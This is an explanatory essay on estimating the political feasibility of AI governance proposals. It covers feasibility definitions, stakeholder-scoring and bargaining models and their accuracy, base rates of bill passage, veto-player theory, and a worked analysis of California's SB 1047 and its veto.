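# Judging the political feasibility of AI governance proposals

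## What does it mean to call an AI rule politically feasible?

The political feasibility of a proposal is the chance that, under stated conditions, lawmakers will adopt it and agencies and companies will then carry it out by a stated date. People who work on public policy routinely estimate this chance, mostly without writing it down. They do so, for example, when a legislator's aide chooses which of two drafts to put forward or a campaign group decides where to spend the year's money.

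Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, use "AI governance proposal" to mean any plan to gain AI's benefits and limit its risks by governing how people build or use AI systems. By mid-September 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. Supporters of those bills had to guess whether the House would ever vote on them.

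### From voluntary promises to a halt

Many of the disputed proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The lightest rule for these models is a voluntary commitment, in which a company says what it will do but may later change its mind. In October 2023, OpenAI published its approach to frontier risk at the request of the UK government. Narayanan and colleagues note that some of the provisions no longer apply, and that OpenAI has since disbanded the team it had assigned to work on aligning very advanced systems.

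A transparency law turns part of such a promise into a duty. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the state does not approve their models. An audit rule adds a check by an outsider. The "Zero Trust" framework, which three American civil society groups released in August 2023, would give independent auditors full access to a company's data and programming interfaces. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, as combining disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary by developer size.

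Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before training or releasing a covered model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) lists pre-approvals and "release gates" as possible next steps for national regulation. The most restrictive option is a halt, which forbids further development past some point. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* surveys proposals for both temporary and permanent pauses.

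Two other instruments apply across this range. A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, whatever the rule requires, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them (10^26, for example). Export controls restrict who abroad may buy advanced chips, and the US government has applied them to China since October 2022.

The order from light to strict is only rough. A transparency law with large fines and a low threshold could cost the industry more than a licence requirement that covers only three companies. A licence from an agency that approves every application may do less good than a serious audit.

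### How a proposal becomes law

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill, a committee examines and amends it, and the majority party's leaders largely decide whether the full chamber votes. This is why Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, which the president then signs or vetoes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The process is similar in the states, with a governor in place of the president. Most state legislatures can pass an ordinary bill by simple majority, but many meet for only part of the year, so a bill may fail because the session ends before a vote. In the European Union, the Commission, the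 EU's executive, drafts nearly all laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on a text. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. No one has a veto like the US president's. An EU regulation such as the AI Act binds directly in every member state, though some of its duties may start years after adoption.

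Governments can also make rules without a new statute. A US agency can write a regulation under an existing law, but it faces different obstacles. *The Political Analyst’s Toolbox*, a teaching text for policy students, gives the example of an education secretary who wants to cut off federal loans to students at predatory colleges. The secretary must ask whether the department has the legal authority, whether the White House will approve, whether the rule will survive in court, and whether Congress will reverse it.

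### Power, probability and constraints

Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, defined the term in three connected ways. For an actor, feasibility means how much power that person or body has to influence policy and carry it out. A committee chair, for example, has a better chance of passing the same audit bill than a newcomer from the minority party. For a policy option, it means the probability assigned to that option. Dror wrote of a probability distribution, which leaves room for uncertainty about the figure. For a given time, it means the range of alternatives open then. A serious accident may bring a licensing bill into that range.

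An estimate of "60% feasible" is usually a probability, the second of Dror's definitions, but writers disagree about what it is the probability of. *The Political Analyst's Toolbox* counts only getting a policy "on the books", and uses a separate term, political sustainability, for whether the policy survives and produces results. Webber's 1985 definition, which Skodvin (2007) quotes in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, is how likely a proposal is to pass, be carried out, and solve or ease the problem. The same bill could be 60% feasible by the *Toolbox* definition and 5% feasible by Webber's.

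The complaint of Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, was that people call things politically infeasible without saying what stands in the way. An engineer who says that a bridge is infeasible can name the load that the steel won't bear. Majone wanted the same of political judgments. A proposal is feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints, and a constraint is any feature of the situation that can affect the policy's results and that the policy maker does not control. The political ones fall into three groups:

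- **Resources:** the sponsor has too few favours to call in, or too little time on the legislative calendar.
- **Distribution:** the costs and benefits fall in a way that some group with influence won't accept.
- **Institutions:** the rules of the process stop the proposal, for instance because it needs 60 votes and has 54.

A case from *The Political Analyst's Toolbox* shows why it helps to translate "politically infeasible" into specific constraints. In 2007–08 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, proposed charging vehicles that entered Manhattan's business district at peak hours. The plan failed, even though voters favoured it by about two to one and a broad coalition of businesses and environmentalists backed it. "Politically infeasible" would have been a correct but fairly useless forecast. In Majone's terms, the institutional constraint was that the city needed a state law to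 impose the charge, and the Speaker of the state Assembly could refuse to hold a vote. The distributional constraint was that the cost would have fallen on drivers from outlying districts whose legislators the Speaker needed. Supporters who knew this could try to compensate those drivers or wait for another Speaker, and anyone judging the plan's feasibility would know to reassess it if either constraint changed. The state legislature authorised a charge in 2019, under a different Speaker, and tolling began in January 2025.

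In Skodvin's account of Norway's carbon dioxide tax, energy-intensive industry on the mainland won an exemption, while the offshore petroleum sector, which mattered far more to the economy, had to accept a rising tax burden through the 1990s. Skodvin argues that an industry can block a rule it opposes only if decision-makers who represent its interests are in a position to turn the vote. So a person who predicts that AI developers will stop a licensing bill should be able to say which legislators would do it for them, and at which vote. Without those details, "the companies will kill it" is not yet a translation in Majone's sense.

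Underdal (1991) observed that analysts normally take preferences, resources and institutions as given when they judge feasibility. Philosophers dispute how far they should do so. Carey (2025) adds in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that people use feasibility judgments to compare options and assign blame as well as to predict.

### Four things "it can't pass" may mean

Majone also noticed that people confuse feasibility with political cost. In arguments over AI bills, "it can't pass" can mean at least four different things, and each claim needs different evidence.

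The plainest meaning of "politically infeasible" is that lawmakers will not adopt the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) offered evidence for such a claim by describing a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. That evidence applies to one Congress and one president, so any claim that relies on it should include a date.

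Often, though, the speaker means that passing the bill would take too much political capital. The leaders could pass it, but they would have to use up goodwill and floor time that they want for something else. The claim describes the leaders' priorities, though it sounds like a forecast. It can suddenly stop being true if the issue becomes a higher priority for them, even if no legislator changes their mind about AI.

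A third speaker means that only a weaker version can pass. The discussion then involves two bills, and it matters a great deal which provisions have to go. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law adopted in 2025, is narrower than SB 1047, the related bill that preceded it. In Congress, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte worked together on a draft that would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A supporter and a critic of such a draft may agree on which votes it would get but disagree about whether the remaining provisions are worth having.

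The last claim is that lawmakers would adopt the rule but nobody would carry it out. A rule becomes binding when it is adopted, but it is implemented only when an agency and the regulated firms do what it says, and often they don't. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record, so the true share could be higher. Still, a forecaster who considers only whether a rule will pass ignores a large risk that it won't be implemented. Legislators know about this risk and sometimes write laws to reduce it. *The Political Analyst's Toolbox* gives the example of US employment discrimination law, where Congress relied on private lawsuits because it feared that a hostile president would gut enforcement by an agency.

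The word "feasible" can also mislead by suggesting that governments are likely to adopt a measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of a series of verification measures, but it assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. A "high" rating means that its authors know of no major technological hurdle, which gives no reason to expect a government to adopt the measure. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI governance and had them rate desirability and probability separately. Most of them thought robust global governance of AI highly desirable but considerably less probable.

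### Counting effect as well as passage

Suppose that the aim is to get a rule that works. Three things then have to happen, and their chances multiply:

P(works) = P(adopted) × P(implemented if adopted) × P(effective if implemented)

Suppose two hypothetical bills are meant to stop developers from releasing dangerous models without proper testing. The weaker bill would require developers to publish a safety plan, while the stronger one would require them to pass an outside audit before release.

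| | Adopted | Implemented if adopted | Effective if implemented | Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bill | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| Strong bill | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.072 |

The weak bill is three times as likely to pass and is easier to carry out, but the strong bill is still one and a half times as likely to work overall. Choosing by the chance of passing alone would therefore favor the wrong bill. The strong bill keeps its lead as long as its chance of passing stays above about 13%.

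With other numbers, the reversal disappears. In *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a calculation of this sort on several kinds of AI rule. Language models playing politicians, voters and companies supplied the chance of adoption, and the researchers coded effectiveness by hand, as a single figure covering the last two steps of the chain. Voluntary commitments scored 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 and a licence for frontier models scored 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.06, so the weaker measure still scored higher. The licence would have needed a 21% chance of adoption to match it. In a scenario set just after an attack on the power grid, the models put the licence's chance of adoption at 82%. These figures are not measurements, and Le and colleagues put weight on the ordering and the shift between scenarios, and little on the absolute values. But the figures show how much a judgement of feasibility depends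 on the stated conditions.

A ban on AI-generated voices in robocalls scored highest in the comparison, at 0.66. This is eleven times the licence's score, but it doesn't show that the ban is the better proposal, because the two address different harms and the formula can rank only proposals that share a goal. The formula also treats a rule as either fully effective or not effective at all, whereas most rules reduce a harm by some amount. An analyst with better information would replace the last probability with the expected size of the reduction.

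An estimate of the strong bill's chance of implementation should assume that the bill has passed. In that case, there would probably be more political support for AI regulation than there is now, and perhaps a better-funded agency. But support can fade once a scandal is over, leaving the agency with a demanding law to implement and few supporters in the legislature.

Passing the weak bill could also affect the strong bill's chances. It might build an agency and a body of evidence that make the strong bill easier to adopt later, or it might let legislators feel they have dealt with the matter and use up the attention the strong bill needed. Comparing the table's two rows leaves out this effect, which in some cases could matter more than anything in them.

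## Which formal methods estimate feasibility, and how well do they work?

People usually estimate a bill's chance of passing from their experience with similar bills. Since the 1960s, political scientists have proposed written procedures that make these estimates easier to check. The simplest are checklists, and the most elaborate is a computer model of bargaining. Most need similar information: who can affect the decision, what those people want, how much power they have and how much they care.

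### Checklists

Arnold Meltsner, an American scholar of public policy, proposed in 1972 that analysts take an inventory before judging feasibility. They list the actors who could affect the decision and record each one's motivations (what the actor wants), beliefs (what the actor thinks is true about the problem and the proposal) and resources (money, votes, expertise, access to the press). They also list the sites where people will make the decision, such as a subcommittee, a budget office or a court.

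One developer may oppose a hypothetical transparency bill in a state legislature because its lawyers think publishing safety plans would reveal trade secrets, and an amendment could resolve that concern. The same amendment won't help if another developer opposes the bill because of the cost. Sites matter because influence in one place may be useless in another. A parents' group can fill a committee room but know nobody in the governor's office when the governor decides whether to sign the bill.

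*Analyzing Political Feasibility* (Webber 1986) lists six factors that mostly describe the proposal's situation: timeliness, support, ideological consistency, bureaucratic support, the definition of policy failure, and policy consensus. For the transparency bill, an analyst might ask whether the legislature is dealing with AI this session, who backs the bill, and whether it fits the majority's views on regulation. The analyst would also ask whether the agency that must read the safety plans wants the job, whether people agree that voluntary commitments have failed, and whether they agree on a replacement. Webber thought analysts could fill in the framework by studying past policies that succeeded or by reasoning in advance.

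A checklist can also help in drafting the bill. In *Designing Politically Feasible Solutions*, Underdal (1991) suggested asking what minimum a proposal must satisfy to be adopted and carried out, what is the most anyone can hope to achieve, and what the proposal would look like if its only aim were to succeed politically. A transparency bill written only to succeed might ask developers to publish whatever safety documents they already have. Supporters can then see how much they can add before losing the votes they need.

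Neither Meltsner's inventory nor Webber's factors produce a probability, so two careful analysts could fill in the same list and still disagree about whether a bill will pass.

### Expert panels

Dror proposed estimating probabilities with the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation had developed. The organiser of a Delphi panel asks each expert separately for an estimate and their reasons, then sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or stubborn member to sway the others.

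Dror devised three schemes for using such panels to handle time spans, probabilities and combinations of conditions. A panel on AI policy might estimate the chance that Congress adopts licensing for frontier models by the end of 2028 if a serious accident has happened, and the chance if none has. Dror wanted panels to consider the main actors' capacities and intentions, public opinion, how the actors affect one another, and the rules under which they compete.

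*Governing rapid technological change*, the survey of experts on European AI governance, used a policy Delphi, a variant in which the organiser looks for the range of opinion and does not push for agreement. This is probably better for a disputed subject, since experts can converge because they have learned from one another or simply because they have seen where the majority stands. If all twenty members of a panel misjudge what the governor wants, further rounds are likely to make them more confident in the mistake.

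### Scoring an AI bill

In the 1970s, the American political scientists William Coplin and Michael O'Leary developed PRINCE, a method that a single analyst can carry out on one sheet of paper. GovLoop's *How Do You Analyze Stakeholders?* explains that the name comes from four actions they thought necessary for political success: probe, interact, calculate and execute.

The calculation uses three scores for each actor. Position runs from −5 (firmly against) to +5 (firmly for). Power and salience, meaning how much the actor cares about this issue compared with others, run from 1 to 5. The analyst multiplies the three. A neutral actor has no position to multiply, so the analyst uses power times salience. These are invented scores for the transparency bill:

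| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | +5 | 3 | 5 | +75 |
| Child-safety groups | +3 | 2 | 3 | +18 |
| AI developers | −3 | 4 | 4 | −48 |
| Investors | −5 | 3 | 5 | −75 |
| Governor | Neutral | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The score is the sum of the positive products plus half the neutral ones, divided by the sum of all the products with their signs ignored:

(75 + 18 + 7.5) / (75 + 18 + 48 + 75 + 15) = 100.5 / 231 = 0.44

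The table is most useful for comparing strategies. If the sponsor agrees to protect trade secrets and the developers move from −3 to +1, their product becomes +16 and the score rises to 116.5/199 = 0.59. If the developers instead keep their position but lose interest, perhaps because their lobbyists are busy fighting a worse bill in another state, their salience drops from 4 to 1 and the score rises to 100.5/195 = 0.52. In this example, distracting the developers produces about half the gain of winning them over, and the sponsor doesn't have to amend the bill.

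The 0.44 figure is not really a probability, although people often read it as one. The analyst could have listed the investors as two firms with identical scores, which would have changed the result to 0.33 without any change in the politics.

The bigger flaw is that the score understates the power of one person who can block the bill. If the governor promises to veto it and moves to −5, the score falls only to 93/291 = 0.32, while the bill's real chance falls to about zero unless the legislature can override the veto. New York's congestion charge, the case from *The Political Analyst's Toolbox*, would have had a high score, but one Speaker stopped it.

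Adding the governor's support to everyone else's is a mistake because a veto player's agreement is necessary, and support elsewhere can't replace it. A better calculation leaves the governor out of the sum, which gives 93/216 = 0.43, and multiplies that by the chance that the governor signs. If that chance is even, the result is about 0.22, and if the governor is certain to veto the bill and nobody can override the veto, it is zero. This still treats 0.43 as the chance that the bill passes the legislature, though committee chairs and party leaders can also block it there.

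PolicyMaker, a program by Michael Reich of the Harvard School of Public Health and the software developer David Cooper, avoids part of the problem by keeping separate totals. The user defines the policy, describes the players, designs strategies and then estimates how each strategy would change the players' positions and power. The program multiplies each player's power by their strength of position. It then adds up the results separately for supporters, opponents and players who haven't taken a side, whose strength of position it sets at 5. It doesn't score salience separately, though users judge strength of position partly by the money and staff time a player commits.

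With the numbers from the PRINCE table, the supporters of the transparency bill would have 21, the opponents 27 and the uncommitted governor 25. These separate totals show that the governor carries more weight than all the supporters together, which a user couldn't tell from the single figure of 0.44. Under the program's guidance, a bill has good chances only if support greatly exceeds opposition, so this one would count as difficult. The program still can't represent a veto, because it would only add a hostile governor's 25 to the opponents' total.

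PolicyMaker also averages the effects of several strategies on the same player, which can produce odd results. Suppose protecting trade secrets would move the developers to +1 and a later starting date would move them only to −1. If the sponsor offers both, the program puts the developers at 0, although they should like both concessions at least as much as trade-secret protection alone. Reich and Cooper warn users not to confuse a completed analysis with reality, and label their sample analysis of President Clinton's health reform as fiction.

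Most of the field uses they list are in health policy, from school health insurance in Egypt to drug policy in eight developing countries. A guide from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2020) has similar steps, with analysts interviewing stakeholders before they assess position and power. The UK government's *Understanding stakeholders and political networks*, a guide for diplomats and development workers, adds a map of who has access to whom. On such a map, a child-safety group with little power of its own might matter because its director used to work for the governor.

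### The expected-utility model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, used much the same inputs as PRINCE but tried to calculate how the players would respond to one another. His expected-utility model applies to issues whose possible outcomes can be placed along a line, such as the size of a fine or the level of a compute threshold. Each player has a position on the line, potential influence and salience, which is how much the player cares about the issue.

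Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, describes the basic step as a choice by player A about whether to challenge player B. A compares two expected values:

EU(challenge) = S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win)

EU(no challenge) = Q × U(status quo) + (1 − Q) × [T × U(better) + (1 − T) × U(worse)]

U is the value A puts on an outcome. S is B's salience, which serves as the chance that B will resist, since a player who cares little tends to give in. P is A's chance of winning if B resists, counting the support A expects from others. Q is the chance that B will stay put if A does nothing, and is set at 0.5 when there is no better information. If B does move, T is the chance that this helps A, on the assumption that B moves towards the median position.

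Suppose a developer is deciding whether to challenge a bill's sponsor over raising the compute threshold. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The issue's salience to the sponsor is 0.8 and the developer's chance of winning a contested challenge is 0.4, so a challenge is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. If the developer waits, the sponsor may keep the same position, which is worth 0.5, or move towards a compromise worth 0.7. If these outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worth 0.60, so the developer waits. But if the sponsor becomes busy with the state budget and salience drops to 0.5, a challenge is worth 0.70 and the developer should challenge.

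The program makes this comparison from both sides of every pair of players, and also estimates how each player thinks the other sees the contest. Ten players make 45 pairs. Players change position in response to the challenges they face, and the program then recalculates.

The result is a predicted point on the line, which an analyst could use to forecast the compute threshold negotiators will settle on. It is less suited to forecasting whether the bill will pass, because a failed bill isn't a compromise between the positions, and neither the line nor a PRINCE score represents a governor's veto well.

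Outsiders have had trouble checking the details of Bueno de Mesquita's model. His former firm owned the code, and he had not published it. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith of Australia's defence research organisation tried to rebuild the program from his publications. They found errors and inconsistent notation in the published equations and had to fill several gaps with their own interpretation, but they reproduced his published results to what they considered adequate accuracy. They couldn't examine how he collected the input data from experts, because he had not described this in the open literature.

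### What the accuracy figures mean

The best-known claim for the expected-utility model is that it is right 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, whose evaluations at the agency contributed to a reported total of more than 1,700 cases. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita has been a fellow, the forecasts were made before the events, and the CIA compared them with its own analysts' forecasts.

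Bueno de Mesquita has written that the meaning of the 90% is less clear than he would like, since most of the reports don't explain how accuracy was measured. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out that in Feder's 1995 evaluation the government analysts who supplied the data were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of the finding. Feder also found that the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases and the analysts only half as often, and that when the two disagreed, the model proved right. If Feder's scoring was sound, the model added precision to what the analysts already knew about the general direction.

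The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his long study of experts' political forecasts, raised other doubts, which Bueno de Mesquita (2010) quotes and answers in *Judging Judgment*. Tetlock observed that a high success rate means little if the questions are easy, and compared it to forecasting no rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita replied by listing the questions, which included some that weren't easy, such as who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. Tetlock's stronger objection was that beating individual experts is a weak test, because averaging many opinions also beats them.

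Political scientists have tested the model against an average, using decisions by the European Union. The average in question weights each player's starting position by influence times salience and ignores bargaining altogether. Scholz and colleagues reprint data from an earlier EU case that show how it works. Ten governments disagreed about how many years should pass before emission standards applied to medium-sized cars:

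| Preferred delay | Governments | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | UK, France, Italy | 33.6 |

The weighted average is (24.8 × 4 + 9.3 × 7 + 33.6 × 10) / 67.7, or about 7.4 years. The weighted median, which is central to the expected-utility model, is 7, because the governments that wanted ten years have slightly less than half of the total weight. If an expert had put the UK's salience at 95 instead of 90, those governments would have had slightly more than half, and the median would have jumped to 10 while the average stayed at 7.4. No expert can measure salience that finely, and Scholz and colleagues list sensitivity among their concerns about the model.

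In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita compared the old model, a new version and the weighted average on EU issues, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The new version has a fourth input, resolve, which measures how far a player prefers holding firm to reaching agreement. It also allows for uncertainty about whether a rival will fight or compromise. These are the average errors when all governments have equal influence:

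| EU issues | Old model | New model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 issues with data on resolve | 21.5 | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| 37 issues with no earlier policy to fall back on | 29.4 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| All 162 issues in the larger dataset | 30.2 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

The old model, which the 90% figure describes, did worse than the simple average in every row. The new model did best on the nine issues with complete data, but that is a small sample, and its error on them rose from 8.9 to 22.2 when a constant replaced the experts' estimates of resolve. On the 162 issues, which lacked those estimates, it did about as well as the simple average.

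Bueno de Mesquita attributes the weak results to the EU setting, where governments deal with one another constantly and trade favours across issues, whereas his models are for contests in which players may use threats. This explanation is reasonable, but it would also apply to Congress and state legislatures, where members trade votes too. Anyone forecasting the terms of an AI bill should therefore start with the weighted average, and use a more complex model only if it has predicted similar bills better.

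A different bargaining model has beaten the average. Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, tested several models on 162 issues from 66 EU legislative decisions, and one built around salience did best. Its mean error was 19.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is three points lower than the average's error but still large.

Outside the EU, Bueno de Mesquita tested the new model on how democratic about 100 countries would become between 1981 and 2008, using only data from 1980. Assuming no change gave better forecasts than the model for the first decade, but the model did better after 1990. This is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because he already knew the outcomes and the theory behind one of the inputs dates from 2009.

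Training in game theory, the mathematics behind these models, does not seem to help people who forecast without a computer program. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared forecasts for eight conflicts. Game theorists were right 31% of the time, and students using their own judgement 32%. Simulated interaction did best, at 62%. In this method, people role-play the parties and the researcher uses the outcome as the forecast. Supporters of a transparency bill could try it in an afternoon, with colleagues playing the governor, the developers and the committee chair. Le and colleagues gave such roles to language models in *GPS-Bench*, but Green's result came from human players and may not carry over to models.

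In *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, Bueno de Mesquita called comparisons of this kind "exceptionally rare" in political science. None of the accuracy figures above comes from an AI bill.

### How often bills pass

A forecaster can avoid many mistakes by first checking how often bills become law. In the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and fewer than 300 of them (under 2%) became law. This rate understates how many proposals succeed, because Congress often folds the text of one bill into another, such as the annual defence bill. But it is still a useful corrective to a PRINCE score of 0.44.

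State AI bills pass more often. In 2025, state legislators introduced more than a thousand and enacted somewhat over a hundred, or roughly one in ten. The exact rate depends on what counts as an AI bill, and many of the new laws dealt with narrow matters such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. A bill that puts duties on the largest developers faces richer opponents than most of these did, so one in ten is probably too high a starting estimate for it.

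The forecaster then adjusts the base rate using evidence about the particular bill. Suppose 2% of bills pass, which is odds of 1 to 49, and this bill has cleared committee with votes from both parties. If such support were ten times as common among bills that pass as among bills that fail, the odds would rise to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. The factor of ten is invented, and a forecaster would have to estimate the real one from past bills. Committee approval can also be weaker evidence than it seems, as with the AI bills that had cleared committee but were still waiting for a House vote in September 2026.

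PRINCE scores could serve as evidence in the same way. An analyst would have several dozen past technology bills scored and check how many of those near 0.44 became law. The scorers should be people who didn't follow the bills, working from documents written before the votes, because anyone who knows which side won will tend to remember it as more powerful.

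## Who can block an AI bill?

PRINCE scores are a poor guide when one person can block a bill. A separate body of theory covers who these people are and how much change they will accept.

### Veto players

George Tsebelis, a political scientist, set out the best-known version of veto player theory in *Veto Players* (2002). Each veto player agrees to a proposal only if they prefer it to the status quo, the policy that stays in force if nothing passes. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that every veto player prefers the winset. If the winset is empty, no proposal can pass.

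Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly a government regulates frontier models, and current policy is at 10. Each veto player has an ideal point on the scale and prefers policies closer to it. A player whose ideal point is 30 will accept any rule between 10 and 50, because current policy is 20 points away. A player at 60 will accept any rule between 10 and 100. If both must agree, they can pass any rule between 10 and 50.

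A third veto player at 20 would lower the limit from 50 to 30. One at 8 would empty the winset, because this player thinks current policy is already too strict. But a new player at 45 would change nothing, since that player would accept everything the player at 30 accepts. Adding a veto player therefore either shrinks the room for change or leaves it the same. When the status quo lies between two players' ideal points, any move makes one of them worse off. A wider gap between players leaves more policies stuck in this way, so one hostile governor may be a bigger obstacle than five like-minded committees.

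Tsebelis tested the theory on labour laws in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Coalition governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. This supports the theory for parliamentary systems and, less directly, for Congress or a state legislature.

### Pivotal voters

Members of a chamber have different ideal points, so Keith Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), asked which member's vote decides the result under each voting rule. In a simple example, the 100 US senators have ideal points at each whole number from 1 to 100, and the status quo is 20. A bill for stricter rules needs 60 votes to end debate. The 60 senators who most favor regulation are numbers 41 to 100, so senator 41 is pivotal and will accept anything up to 62.

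If the president opposes any new rule and vetoes the bill, supporters need 67 votes to override. The pivotal voter is then senator 34, who will accept at most 48. A senator in the middle of the chamber would like about 50, so the majority has to give up very little here to overcome the veto.

If the status quo is 35 instead, senator 34 thinks current policy is slightly too strict and sides with the president. The veto therefore holds and nothing passes, although 65 senators want stricter rules. Krehbiel used the term "gridlock interval" for the range of policies that nobody can change. In this example it runs from 34 to 60, because a veto stops any tightening of a policy above senator 34's position, and a minority can stop any loosening of a policy below senator 60's position.

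US federal policy on frontier models has mostly relied on voluntary commitments, which puts it near the least regulated end of the scale. That should make it fairly easy to change. If it still doesn't change, either most members of Congress want little more regulation than there is now, or something else stops bills before the pivotal voters can vote on them.

### Blockers outside the formal count

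Krehbiel's model covers only bills that reach the floor, and most never do. A committee chair can decline to hold a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Party leaders can decline to schedule a floor vote. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that majority leaders use this power mainly to block bills that most of their own party opposes.

Budget committees can stop bills too. In California, the appropriations committees set aside bills that would cost the state more than a modest amount, then announce decisions on hundreds of them in one rapid hearing, usually without giving reasons. In August 2024, they stopped roughly a third of these bills.

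A president's stated opposition can hurt a bill's chances long before any veto, because congressional leaders don't like to spend floor time on a bill that the president will reject. In September 2026, Roll Call reported that President Trump had called the concern about AI a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he didn't see any proposal far enough along to get a vote.

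These blockers are weaker than true veto players because others can sometimes get around them. In the House, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to force a vote the Speaker opposes. A senator can ask to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which skips the committee but fails if any senator objects. Supporters can also attach the text to a bill that Congress has to pass. An analyst should note what each workaround would require, since a Speaker's opposition matters much less if 218 members are ready to sign a petition.

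### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and some costly modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the law.

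The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly Appropriations Committee let it through on August 15 with large amendments. Wiener gave up a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and criminal penalties for lying to it. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices unless there was harm or an imminent threat. The amendments also replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard, which developers had feared would be impossible to meet, with "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9.

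By then some members of Congress from Wiener's own party opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and seven other California Democrats, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

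A veto-player analysis in late May would have listed the Assembly, the Senate and the governor as formal veto players, and the Appropriations Committee and the Assembly's Speaker as informal blockers. The Senate had passed the bill almost unanimously, and Democrats held more than three quarters of the Assembly. Governor Newsom had vetoed about 15% of the bills that reached him the year before. But his state had a very large AI industry, and on May 29 he warned at an event in San Francisco that over-regulation could put California in a "perilous position". An analyst who gave the bill a 75% chance of reaching him, and a 65% chance of his signature if it did, would have given it a 49% chance of being signed into law.

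At the end of August the first of those figures was 100%. Support had also grown: Anthropic, which had asked for many of the amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk backed it. A method that adds up support would have rated the bill's prospects higher than ever. But the outcome now depended only on Newsom, and he had more reason to veto the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the letter and Pelosi's statement meant that he could veto it without seeming to break with his party. If all this cut the chance of his signature from 65% to 45%, the bill was slightly less likely to become law after passing both houses than it had been in May.

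So an analyst could not have predicted the veto with confidence in either month, but by August would have known that Newsom's opinion mattered more than all the rest. Pelosi and Lofgren had no vote in Sacramento, but their opposition mattered because it might influence him. Supporters of the bill who counted them as just a few more opponents would have underestimated their importance.

An override was never likely. It would have taken 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had that many votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, where 16 members hadn't voted. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

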